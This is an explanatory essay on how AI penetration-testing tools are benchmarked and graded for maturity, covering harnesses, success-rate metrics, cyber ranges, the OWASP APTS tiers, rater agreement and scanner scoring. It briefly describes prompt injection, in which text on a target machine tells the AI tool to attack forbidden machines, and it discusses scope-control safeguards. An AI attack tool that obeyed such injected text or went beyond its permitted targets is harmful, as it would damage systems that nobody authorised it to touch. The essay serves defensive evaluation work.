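# Objective maturity benchmarks for AI security tools, and the problem of measuring offensive AI capability reproducibly

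## Security tools that use AI, and the ways they are tested

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system that aims to find weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *penetration testing* describes assessors who try to defeat a system's security features under set constraints, often with the same programs that real attackers use. In most tests, the assessors look for combinations of weaknesses, on one or more machines, that give more access than any single weakness would.

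Al-Sinani and Mitchell's *The Rise and Rise of LLM-powered PenTesting Systems* traces penetration testing to the "tiger teams" that government and industry formed in the 1960s to probe their own systems. A NIST guide divides the work into planning (scope, rules and permission), discovery, attack and reporting. Much of the skill lies in choosing a path through the target, reading each program's output and adjusting the plan, which makes the work expensive. A professional may spend around 80 hours on one engagement, and recent estimates put the worldwide shortage of security workers at 4.7 to 4.8 million. Older automation mostly handled scanning and other early steps.

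Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that take in and produce text, expanded what software could do. In July 2023, researchers described a prototype that attacked a deliberately vulnerable Linux machine by itself. PentestGPT followed a month later. It suggested steps to a human operator, who typed the commands and reported back. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found 2 papers on such systems from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026.

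Because there are so many tools, people want to know how good each one is and whether one is more mature than another. Some proposals grade a product's features on levels, and one of them uses twelve criteria. Most research runs the tool against test systems and counts successes. Judging whether either method is objective requires knowing what it measures.

### Model, harness and tool

A language model cannot run a program or keep a record between calls, so the software around it does both. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) calls this software the harness and describes its central loop. In a penetration test, the harness sends the model a prompt with the goal and the results so far. The model proposes an action, such as a command that lists the machines on a network. The harness executes the command and adds the output to the next prompt.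 The loop repeats until the tool reaches its goal or hits a limit.

The limit on steps or time can determine whether a tool passes a test. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 18 prototypes. Where the prototypes' papers stated a limit, it was between 15 and 60 steps, or between 10 minutes and 48 hours. A tool that needed 61 steps would count as a failure even under the highest of those step limits.

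The same two researchers have also published a 630-line harness, short enough to read in full. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes it as one loop nested inside another. A planner keeps a written task list for the whole attack and picks the next job. An executor takes that job, issues commands on a Linux machine inside the target network and corrects commands that fail. It stops when the model considers the job done or when it has used up its rounds. The executor then returns a summary to the planner, and the harness discards the executor so that the text the model must read stays short over hours of work. Users can change the model and keep everything else.

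The tool is the whole product, made up of the model, harness, security programs and settings, but not the target network. Cochise, for example, includes Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with common penetration-testing programs installed. The boundaries between products can be unclear. PentestGPT now runs on top of Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, so one product's harness sits inside another's, and PentestGPT currently works only with Anthropic's models. Many researchers call the harness a "scaffold", while some use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before a run and "harness" for the software that executes it. Gertler and colleagues drop that distinction because the contents keep changing during the run.

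They argue more broadly that a score reflects both the model and the harness, even when a publication presents it as a property of the model. They cite scores for the same model that differ several-fold between harnesses.

### Capability, reliability and maturity

Capability is whether a tool can do a task at all, and reliability is how often it succeeds. Maturity is how developed and usable the product is, judged by whether it has documentation, controls on what it may access, readable reports, and a maintainer.

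A tool can score high on capability and much lower on reliability. Suppose it succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others. Researchers measure capability with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. They measure reliability with pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, which is *p*^*k*. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Over three attempts, its pass@k is about 97% and its pass^k is 34.3%.

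In 2025 Sean Heelan ran OpenAI's o3 model a hundred times on part of the code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and eight runs correctly identified a security flaw (Happe and Cito, 2025, *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*). At that rate, fifty runs would have about a 98% chance of finding the flaw at least once, but the chance of two runs in a row both finding it would be under 1%. Which figure matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone searching source code can try again, provided they can tell right answers from wrong ones, but a failed attack on a live network may crash the target or lock the accounts that the next attempt needs.

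Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define reliability more broadly, to include consistency between runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm a failure does. They borrow this approach from aviation and nuclear engineering. Their measure of consistency for a task with success rate *p* is (2*p* − 1)². It is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, so a useless tool can be perfectly consistent. In their tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

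A tool's maturity can differ from both its capability and its reliability, as Cochise shows. Happe and Cito ran it against Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a practice network of five Windows servers in three domains, the administrative units of a corporate network. They made five runs with each of two models. Every run took over at least one domain, and with each model three of the five runs took over all three. Cochise can therefore compromise the whole practice network, but its reliability at that task is 60%, measured on a very small sample. It is also immature as a product, as its makers acknowledge. They offer it for research, say they do not intend to provide an operational assistant for attack teams, and start every test with access to the network. A commercial product with good documentation and careful permissions could fail on GOAD every time and still score higher than Cochise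 on a scale that grades features.

Different users of these results need different properties. A company that buys a tool for regular testing needs reliability and maturity, because a tool that succeeds only once in a dozen runs is little use to it. An AI developer deciding whether to release a model must consider capability first, because an attacker can often retry. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model so dangerous that it started an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Some sceptics answered that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, so both sides could cite test results.

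Public bodies also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber capabilities of AI since 2023 with progressively harder tests, as it explains in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It found Claude Mythos Preview ahead of its predecessors. However, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that, in the same evaluation, the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks.

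### Five kinds of test

The simplest tests need no harness. The model answers questions about network security, cryptography or known attackers, usually in multiple-choice or short-answer form, and its answers are checked against a key. *KaliBench* (2026) lists seven such question sets and argues that they largely measure recall. Its own tasks are somewhat closer to practice, since the model has to turn a plain-language request into an exact, executable command for a real security program.

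Capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) come from competitions and training courses for people. The contestant receives a description and access to a file or a running service, and must find a hidden string, called the flag. A program checks the submitted string and awards 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Cybench, a widely used set, draws 40 tasks from professional competitions, and NYU CTF Bench has 200 from a university contest. Happe and Cito distinguish "Jeopardy" contests, which are sets of separate puzzles sorted by topic, from contests in which each team defends its own network while attacking the others. Jeopardy puzzles are easier to score but less realistic, because the contestant knows where the target is and that it has a flaw, and faces no defender.

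A third method uses flaws already found in real software and recorded, usually in the public catalogue CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The tester restores the unrepaired version and asks the tool to reproduce the flaw. CyberGym, the largest such set that He and colleagues list, has 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects and gives the tool only the code and a description of the flaw, as *CyberFactory* (2026) explains. Other sets already supply an input that triggers the flaw and instead ask for a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to an attacker's advantage.

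How much the tester reveals about a vulnerability greatly changes the task of exploiting it. In a 2024 experiment with 15 known vulnerabilities, GPT-4 exploited 87% when given their catalogue descriptions and 7% without them. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these percentages are a poor guide to current tools. But the gap shows that "exploits known vulnerabilities" can refer to two quite different tests, depending on whether the tool is given the description.

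Cyber ranges are simulated networks of several machines, where an attack takes many steps that depend on earlier ones. The ranges that AISI uses imitate small company networks without defenders, and the attacker starts with access to the network. In results from May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a range called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and another called "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Showing such differences requires repeated attempts, because one successful run by each model would have made the two models look equal.

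The last kind of test has the tool search real, current software for flaws. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent for vulnerability research, found an exploitable memory error in the database program SQLite in 2024, and in 2025 Heelan's work with o3 also turned up a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. Tests built on known flaws can reveal new ones too. *SecRespond* (2026) notes that agents working on CyberGym's projects found flaws that the maintainers had missed. A confirmed discovery is strong evidence of capability, and the tool cannot have memorised the answer if nobody had published the flaw. However, the number of discoveries makes a poor score, because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains in total.

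### Benchmarks, repeated measurements and the word "objective"

Happe and Cito use dictionary definitions to distinguish three terms that much of the literature blurs. A testbed is any facility or means for testing something in development. A baseline is a set of observations, usually an initial one, used for comparison. A benchmark is either a standard by which others may be judged or a standardised problem used for comparison. A baseline can become a benchmark by serving as such a standard. A testbed can become a standardised problem, and so a benchmark, if it consists of separate test cases with a measurable success rate. For example, GOAD is a testbed, Cochise's results on GOAD can serve as a baseline for the next tool, and Cybench's 40 separately scored tasks make a benchmark.

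Different groups can use a benchmark to settle a disagreement only if they can get the same results again. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing researchers, defines three degrees of this in *Artifact Review and Badging*. A result is repeatable if the researchers who got it can reliably get it again, reproducible if an independent group can get it with the original group's artifacts (its software, scripts and data), and replicable if an independent group can get it with artifacts developed completely independently. For an attack tool, a second laboratory would test reproducibility by using the first laboratory's target machines and settings, and replicability by building comparable targets of its own.

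In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), ACM announced that it had swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" to match other sciences, so older papers may use the terms the other way round. ACM also requires results to agree "with stated precision", which suits tools whose behavior varies between runs. If a tool takes over a network in three runs of five, a second team doesn't need to see the same three runs succeed, but it should find a similar success rate, within a margin the first team has stated.

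People who call a benchmark objective may mean that the result does not depend on who grades it. A program that compares two strings gives the same result whoever runs it, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* calls such graders objective for that reason. A judgement that a tool "plans well" can depend on the grader unless the scale defines good planning.

They may also mean that the result does not depend on the laboratory, which is a harder requirement to meet. An earlier version of ACM's rules, *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), quotes the international vocabulary of measurement, in which reproducibility covers measurements made in different places, by different operators and with different measuring systems. An impartial flag-checker can still run in a test environment that nobody else can rebuild.

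In its most demanding sense, "objective" means independent of any choice of values, which is hard for a single overall grade to achieve. Rabanser and colleagues compute their overall reliability score as an equal average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave out safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe, and they accept that other uses may call for other weights. Two laboratories that follow the formula should get the same number, but the equal weights are still a choice. A maturity grade for security tools needs similar choices, such as whether a clear report should count as much as a compromised server.

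## Turning a tool's features into maturity levels

An assessor can grade a tool on its features without a test network by finding out what the tool contains and how it works, then comparing the answers with a written scale. Ophoff, Egbu and Kavianpour (2025), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of AI-Based Penetration Testing Tools*, proposed the twelve-criterion scale mentioned earlier. They presented it at a workshop on security and AI during ESORICS, a European computer security conference.

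Ophoff and colleagues observed that the market is fragmented and the technology changes quickly, so people poorly understand how capable and mature the available tools are. They reviewed recent research and sorted criteria for assessing the tools into four categories: AI sophistication, action capabilities, features, and requirements. Each criterion has its own maturity levels, which they say enable "an objective benchmark of tool capabilities". Their review, now more than a year old, found that LLM agents had advanced towards exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. In most cases the tools still needed a person, and the review found no fully autonomous ones.

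Written levels could make a grade objective, meaning that it no longer depends on who does the grading. Other scales for the same kind of tool, and older scales for other technology, show that this is hard to achieve.

### Older scales and current ones

From the late 1980s, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Capability Maturity Model to help the US Department of Defense judge software contractors. At the lowest of the model's five levels, "initial", success depends on individual effort, and at the highest, "optimizing", the organisation measures its own work and keeps improving it. A level describes how an organisation works and does not directly measure the quality of any particular program.

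NASA's technology readiness levels, which date from the 1970s, rate how mature a technology is. Level 1 means someone has observed the basic principle, level 6 that a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, and level 9 that the finished system has worked on a real mission. A technology has to pass a demonstration to reach the upper levels.

Several scales rank security tools by autonomy, meaning how much a tool does without a person. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, adapts the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of driving automation. At Level 0, a professional works without any tools, which Mayoral-Vilches considers impossible in practice. At Level 1, the professional uses programs that carry out commands but don't suggest the next one. At Level 5, which he calls aspirational, AI handles every security task in all conditions. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection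 and decision support framework* (2025) presents a similar sequence, from manual work to full autonomy, as a capability maturity model, so it treats more autonomy as more maturity.

Vendors also publish maturity scales. Invicti, which sells dynamic application security testing (DAST) tools that probe web applications while they run, describes one in *What are the 5 maturity levels of AI pentesting?* (2026). Level 1 is a scanner that follows fixed rules, and Level 2 adds AI features such as smarter exploration of a website. A Level 3 tool works out the application's structure and confirms that a flaw is exploitable. At Level 4 the tool pursues a goal that a user sets, and at Level 5 it chooses its own targets and methods. Invicti places mature DAST at Level 3 and describes it as the foundation for the levels above.

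The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (APTS), from the software security nonprofit OWASP, has 173 requirements in eight domains, such as staying within the permitted targets, human oversight, and keeping an audit trail. It is still an early version, numbered 0.1.0. Tier 1 requires a platform to meet 72 of the requirements, Tier 2 adds another 85, and Tier 3 adds the remaining 16. APTS also has four levels of autonomy, which *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026), an unsigned blog post that criticises the standard, describes. At L1, a person orders every action. An L2 tool can link several steps but needs a person's approval before it moves from exploring a target to attacking it. An L3 tool carries out whole attacks within limits that a person has approved, and an L4 tool runs continuously and finds new targets. A platform must reach Tier 3 before it can claim L4.

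### The assumptions behind an overall grade

Anyone who uses levels like these to rank whole tools relies on five assumptions:

1. An assessor can observe the features that the scale grades.
2. Each level has a clear boundary, so that a given tool fits only one.
3. Different assessors give the same tool the same level.
4. Adding or averaging levels from different criteria gives a meaningful total.
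5. Tools with higher totals are more useful.

A scale that only describes tools, one criterion at a time, can do without the assumptions about totals.

The assumption about observation is the easiest to defend. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) scores the autonomy of applications built with AutoGen, a toolkit for AI agents, by inspecting their code for signs of how much impact they can have and how much human oversight they receive. An assessor could inspect the code of an attack tool's harness in the same way to see whether it asks for approval before running a command, keeps a log, or checks each address against a list of permitted targets.

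Buyers of commercial products seldom see the code and must rely on documents and demonstrations. Even reading the code has limits. If a harness tries to keep a tool within its permitted targets through an instruction in the prompt, an inspector can find the instruction but cannot tell from it how often the model will comply. APTS addresses this by requiring the platform to treat the agent as untrusted and to enforce the limits in a way that a compromised agent cannot change. An inspector can check such a control much more easily than how reliably a model follows instructions.

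### Where one level ends and the next begins

The boundaries between levels on the autonomy scales are hard to draw. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) uses Mayoral-Vilches's scale and places current systems at "Levels 3–4". This may mean that some systems have reached Level 3 and others Level 4, but the only characteristic the paper gives, that a person must review findings before submission, applies to both levels and so cannot distinguish them. Invicti acknowledges that its levels are "not rigid categories" and that most tools fall between them. Such levels are adequate for a rough idea of the market, but two careful assessors could give the same tool different levels without either making a mistake.

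A level may also combine properties that don't always occur together. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* compares several scales from AI and robotics. On one, a person approves each action at level 2, while at level 4 the AI acts first and informs the person afterwards. Another grades systems by the length of the tasks they can do, from several minutes at level 2 to a day at level 4. A tool that worked on one target for a day but asked a person to approve every action would be at level 2 on the first scale and level 4 on the second. A single "autonomy" criterion would need a rule for deciding which level to give such a tool.

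*Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* describes a similar problem with products made up of several agents. One agent may explore the network while another writes exploits, and a product may contain both an L1 agent and an L3 agent. The post concludes that the APTS levels don't work for such products. A more modest conclusion is that the scale needs a stated rule, for example that a product takes the level of its most autonomous agent. Assessors also need a rule for settings, since the same product may ask for approval in one mode and run unattended in another. A grade should therefore name the configuration the assessor examined.

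The best reply to all of these objections is that authors can write sharper definitions. For example, "asks for approval before every command that changes the target" leaves much less to the assessor's judgement than "shows advanced planning". OWASP's APTS partly takes this approach. It gives each requirement an identifier, a tier, and a label such as "MUST", and includes procedures for verifying the requirements. An assessor then answers many yes-or-no questions instead of making one broad judgement.

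Yes-or-no questions can still be vague. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* cites a requirement that a platform detect and flag text that resembles an instruction, since a hostile website may contain text designed to redirect the AI. The requirement doesn't specify what counts as such text or how many false alarms are acceptable, so nobody could disprove a vendor's claim to meet it. The post is a weak source for how the standard works in practice, but anyone can check this objection against the standard's wording. A detection rate on a published set of examples would answer the objection.

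### Whether assessors agree

Security analysts disagree about scores even on a widely used scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of flaws. They choose a level on each of several written criteria, and a formula converts their choices into a score. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed people who use the system. Almost half considered the scores inconsistent, and an overwhelming majority agreed that scores differ between raters. The survey collected opinions and did not count actual disagreements, but the respondents were describing an established system with detailed documentation, and a new scale for AI tools would have neither advantage.

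A more direct test is to have several people rate the same things independently and compare their answers. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) analyses the security of a protocol through which AI agents make payments. A research question in the paper is how far independent experts reproduce its risk ratings when they apply the same rubric, which is built partly on CVSS. Anyone who proposes maturity levels could ask the same question about them.

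The percentage of cases in which raters agree is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have agreed by chance. If nearly every tool on the market belongs at level 2, two assessors who write "level 2" without looking will agree almost every time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Let *p*ₒ be the share of cases in which two assessors agree, and *p*ₑ the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each level. Then

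κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 when the assessors always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. In this invented example, two assessors grade 50 tools on one criterion:

| | Assessor Y: level 2 | Assessor Y: level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor X: level 2 | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| Assessor X: level 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 43 | 7 | 50 |

The assessors agree on 44 tools, so *p*ₒ is 0.88. Each assessor gives level 2 to 86% of the tools and level 3 to 14%, so by chance they would agree on 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14, or about 76%. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.50. The table shows that at least one assessor gave level 3 to ten tools, but both gave it to only four of them. If the two levels had been equally common and the assessors had still agreed on 44 tools, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.76.

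Kappa in this form treats every disagreement alike, even though two assessors who give levels 1 and 4 disagree more seriously than two who give levels 3 and 4. Cohen later published a weighted version that penalises larger gaps more heavily. Whoever calculates it has to decide how much worse a three-level gap is than a one-level gap, and that depends on how far apart the levels are.

Small disagreements also add up over many criteria. If two assessors agree 88% of the time on each of twelve criteria, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all twelve grades for only about 22% of tools. Training, worked examples, and a procedure for settling disputes can all help. A scale's developers can measure whether these help enough before they publish it, and publishing a kappa for each criterion would help users judge which grades to trust.

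### Adding the levels together

Even if assessors agreed perfectly, an overall grade would depend on arithmetic that may not be valid for the levels. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished four kinds of measurement, which *Towards Ordinal Data Science* (2023) lists as nominal, ordinal, interval, and ratio. Nominal numbers are only labels, like the numbers on football shirts. Ordinal numbers also give an order. Interval scales, such as degrees Celsius, have equal steps, so the difference between 10 and 20 degrees equals the difference between 20 and 30. Ratio scales, such as length, also have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one thing is twice as long as another.

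Maturity levels are ordinal. Level 3 is above level 2, but the definitions don't guarantee that the steps between levels are equal. In APTS, for example, a platform at Tier 1 must meet 85 more requirements to reach Tier 2, then only 16 more to reach Tier 3. The number of requirements doesn't measure difficulty either, since the last 16 might take more work than the previous 85.

Because only the order matters, any numbering that keeps the order is as good as any other. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a paper on how researchers score search engines, illustrates this with the European Union's classes of sparkling wine, which are ordered from driest to sweetest by sugar content. Numbering each class by the maximum sugar it allows, or by the square of that amount, gives the same order. But the choice of numbering affects sums and averages, and can change which of two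 things scores higher.

Suppose that a scale has three criteria with four levels each. Tool A scores 4, 1 and 3, and tool B scores 2, 3 and 2. A leads by 8 to 7. Now renumber the levels of the second criterion from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 1, 2, 5, 6. Every level is still above the one below it, and neither tool has changed. A's level 1 keeps its value, but B's level 3 now counts as 5:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total |
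|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, original numbers | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Tool B, original numbers | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Tool A, second criterion renumbered | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Tool B, second criterion renumbered | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

B now leads by 9 to 8. B can also lead when all three criteria use the same numbers for their four levels. With 1, 5, 6 and 7, for example, B leads by 16 to 14.

Changing the values assigned to levels can reverse the order of two tools' totals whenever each tool is ahead on at least one criterion. If tool B is ahead of tool A on a criterion, raising the values of all the levels above A's on that criterion leaves A's total the same and can increase B's by any amount. The order is guaranteed to hold only if one tool is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. With twelve criteria, that may be rare. If each criterion were equally likely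 to favor either tool, independently and without ties, one tool would be ahead on all twelve in only 1 of 2,048 pairs. The true share of pairs that meet the condition would be higher, because real criteria are related and ties are common when there are only a few levels. But two products with different strengths would still usually fail it.

Many researchers add up ordinal ratings anyway. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) notes that Rensis Likert, namesake of the Likert scale used in questionnaires, intended people to sum or average the answers to several related questions. Others have objected that averaging cannot turn ordinal data into equal steps, and *Towards Ordinal Data Science* reports that the dispute has gone on for more than 70 years. Likert's method is easiest to defend when the questions all concern the same thing, such as satisfaction with one product, because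 their errors then partly cancel out. The categories in the twelve-criteria proposal are more varied, and it isn't obvious what an average of AI sophistication and requirements would measure.

A second defence of totals is that a scale's designers can declare a step on one criterion to be worth a certain number of points, as a school decides how many marks each exam question carries. The total is then correct by definition, but it expresses the designers' priorities, as do the equal weights in Rabanser and colleagues' reliability score. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) makes this point about the tables that organisations use to combine ratings of likelihood and severity. It argues that the choice of operation for combining the ratings is arbitrary, and that a step counts equally whether it stands for a fixed amount or a tenfold increase. A scale for attack tools has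 the same problem if one criterion's levels stand for one, two and three supported types of target and another's stand for networks of one, ten and a hundred machines.

Averages can also hide a serious failure, which is why Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of theirs. A certificate might grade ten criteria from 0 to 5 and require an average of 3.5. A tool that scores 4 on nine criteria and 0 on staying within its permitted targets would pass with an average of 3.6, even though no buyer should run it on a live network.

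### Whether a higher grade means a better tool

Ophoff and colleagues' review found that the most advanced models performed better when combined with a focused knowledge base and a multi-agent architecture. A criterion that credited these features would therefore have some evidence behind it, but the same grade might mean less after a vendor changed the model.

The evidence is weaker for autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's autonomy (how much it acts without a user's involvement) from its capability (how well it performs on benchmarks). A tool could run for a week without help and find nothing, while a highly capable tool could ask for approval at every step, which a hospital might prefer. In practice, the two are often hard to separate because most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

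On Invicti's scale, a higher level doesn't necessarily mean more reliable findings. Level 3 tools confirm their findings by exploiting them in the running application. Level 5 tools are far more autonomous but, without a strong system for confirming results, may report plausible flaws that don't exist. A buyer who wants few false alarms might reasonably choose a Level 3 product over a Level 5 one. Invicti has a commercial reason to emphasise this because it sells confirmation of findings, but the reasoning is still sound.

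Some definitions of the top level include conditions outside the tool. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* lists four gaps that remain before Level 5. Three concern the tool itself, which would have to confirm that repairs have worked, adjust the scope of a test on its own, and guarantee that it cannot cause damage. The fourth is acceptance by regulators. A tool that had closed the first three gaps could therefore reach Level 5 because a regulator changed its rules, without any change to the software.

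APTS avoids some of this confusion by having a narrower aim. OWASP describes it as a governance standard, not a testing methodology, and its tiers concern whether a platform is safe, controllable and accountable. They don't measure attacking skill, so a Tier 3 platform may still miss flaws that a less carefully governed one would find.

The choice of criteria also affects which vendors score well. Astra Security's *How to Evaluate Autonomous Penetration Testing Security Vendors in 2026* (2026) says the company co-leads APTS. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* warns that the highest tier could favor features Astra's product already has, though it offers no evidence that this has happened and allows that the standard's authors may have good intentions. Still, APTS has no certification body and accepts self-assessment, so a vendor can help write the requirements and then grade its own product against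 them. A buyer can reduce this problem by asking for an outside assessment, which the standard also permits.

Researchers can test directly whether higher grades mean better tools. For example, they could grade twenty tools, run them all against the same targets, and compare the two rankings with a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the results. A strong correlation would support the scale even if its arithmetic had no theoretical justification. If the correlation were weak, the grades would be measuring something other than success at attacks, which could still be worth knowing if the scale were labeled accordingly.

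### Publishing a profile, or defining levels by tests

The simplest way to avoid a misleading total is to report a profile instead, listing the level on each criterion so readers can decide how much each one matters. One respondent in the CVSS survey made the case for this: "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring".

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) made a similar choice in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, where they assessed the maturity of evidence qualitatively and declined to produce a composite score. They examined 22 studies of attacks on AI agents and 11 benchmarks, looking at which systems each study covered, how realistic its setting was, how it defined success, whether it tested defences, and how far others could reproduce it. They were assessing research rather than penetration-testing tools, but they faced the same problem of combining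 unlike properties.

Baek and colleagues recorded whether each study's researchers had released their code, attack prompts, data and evaluation scripts. They chose this over rating reproducibility as low, medium or high because such ratings are subjective. Anyone can check the record, but it gives less information than a rating would, and Baek and colleagues warn that released code may be incomplete or may not run. They leave open how to assess maturity consistently across studies with different attackers, systems and settings.

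Buyers can use a profile of twelve grades to narrow their options by setting a minimum for each criterion, such as level 3 for staying within permitted targets and level 2 for reporting. This partly answers the main objection to profiles, which is that they don't tell buyers which product to choose. Minimums depend only on the order of the levels, so renumbering the levels in the same order doesn't change which tools qualify. A high grade for reporting also can't make up for attacking the wrong machines. Different buyers can apply different minimums to the same published profile, and if several tools qualify, each buyer can weigh their strengths according to its own needs.

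A profile does nothing about vague boundaries or disagreement between assessors. To reduce those, the authors of a scale can define each level by a test that the tool must pass, as NASA's higher readiness levels do. For example, instead of grading "control over scope" as basic, good or advanced, a scale could use these invented levels:

| Level | What the tool must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse to start without a list of permitted targets |
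| 2 | Finish a set number of runs on a test network without contacting any of the forbidden machines there |
| 3 | Do the same when pages on the permitted machines contain instructions to attack the forbidden ones |

An assessor can settle each of these by examining network records, and two assessors with the same records should reach the same answer. The levels also have a clear order, because each situation is harder than the one before. The benchmark's designers can check whether that order holds in practice. If many tools pass level 3 of a criterion but fail level 2, the criterion is probably measuring two different abilities and should be split.

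The same approach works for offensive skill. Baek and colleagues distinguish attacks that change a model's response, attacks that change what an agent does, and attacks that cause a verified change in the outside system. A scale for penetration-testing tools could similarly distinguish naming a flaw, producing an exploit that works on a copy of the software, and gaining access that an independent check confirms.

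Levels of this kind take more work to assess than a checklist, since someone has to build the targets and run the tool many times. They also cover less, because a test network can represent only some of the networks on which a buyer might use the tool. Some aspects of maturity, such as whether a vendor will keep maintaining the product next year, have no obvious test, so a scale that includes them will still need an assessor's judgement.

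## Whether a test score stands for real security work

A maturity level defined by a test is only as informative as the test. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability people take it to measure. Suppose a tool solves 90% of a set of puzzles and then finds no vulnerabilities on a company's badly secured network. Any laboratory might reproduce the puzzle score, but the score would have low construct validity as a measure of penetration testing skill.

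### Scanners marked against known answers

Objective scoring has worked best for scanners, which examine a program or file and report whether it contains a problem. The test's builders plant the flaws, so they know the right answer for every item. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of flawed items that the scanner flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound items that it flags.

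The OWASP Benchmark, a free test for scanners that look for flaws in web applications, combines the two rates into one score:

score = TPR − FPR

Its main version, from 2016, has 2,740 small Java test cases, some with a real flaw and others that only look flawed. A scanner that flags every case has a TPR and an FPR of 100%, so it scores 0. A scanner that flags nothing also scores 0, and one that flags cases at random scores about 0.

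*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of marking to scanners for AI model files. Developers share trained models as files, and some formats, notably Python's Pickle, can run hidden code when someone opens the file. The researchers ran three free scanners, ModelAudit, ModelScan and Fickling, once on each of 170 files they had made themselves, for a total of 510 runs. They grouped the files into 145 families so that renamed copies of one file would not count as separate evidence. Of these families, 70 were malicious, 65 were harmless, and 10 were damaged files with no right answer. The researchers fixed the scanner versions, worked offline, took the right answers from their records of how they made the files, and published the files, raw outputs and scripts.

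Some scanners returned no verdict on many of the files. The table covers the 135 families with a right answer, and its last two rows are calculated from the counts above them.

| | ModelAudit | ModelScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families with a verdict | 135 of 135 | 67 of 135 | 110 of 135 |
| Malicious families flagged, of those judged | 70 of 70 | 22 of 22 | 60 of 60 |
| Harmless families flagged, of those judged | 60 of 65 | 0 of 45 | 50 of 50 |
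| TPR − FPR | 8 points | 100 points | 0 points |
| F1 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

ModelAudit finds every malicious family, for a TPR of 70/70, or 100%, but its FPR is 60/65, or about 92%. Subtracting the FPR from the TPR leaves a score of only 8 points.

F1, a more common measure, combines precision *P* (the share of flagged items that are malicious) with recall *R* (another name for the TPR): F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). F1 does not count harmless files that a scanner leaves unflagged. A scanner that flagged all 135 families would have an F1 of 0.68, almost the same as ModelAudit's.

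Lan and colleagues report coverage alongside F1 because F1 covers only the verdicts a scanner returns. ModelScan made no mistakes in its 67 verdicts but gave none on the other 68 families, including 48 malicious ones. If a user treated "no verdict" as "safe", ModelScan's TPR would fall from 100% to 31%, and its score would fall too. ModelAudit and Fickling both flagged all 48 of those malicious families, so a second scanner can help when the first one fails. But flagging every file that any of the three scanners flagged would give the same result as using ModelAudit alone, including its 60 false alarms.

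Whether a warning counts as a false alarm depends on how the test files are labeled. Lan and colleagues labeled files by whether they were malicious. ModelAudit and Fickling raised their false alarms over harmless files that used custom code to rebuild stored objects. Such code could be dangerous in another file, and a cautious company might want a warning. If the files had been labeled by whether they could run code, many of the same warnings would have counted as correct.

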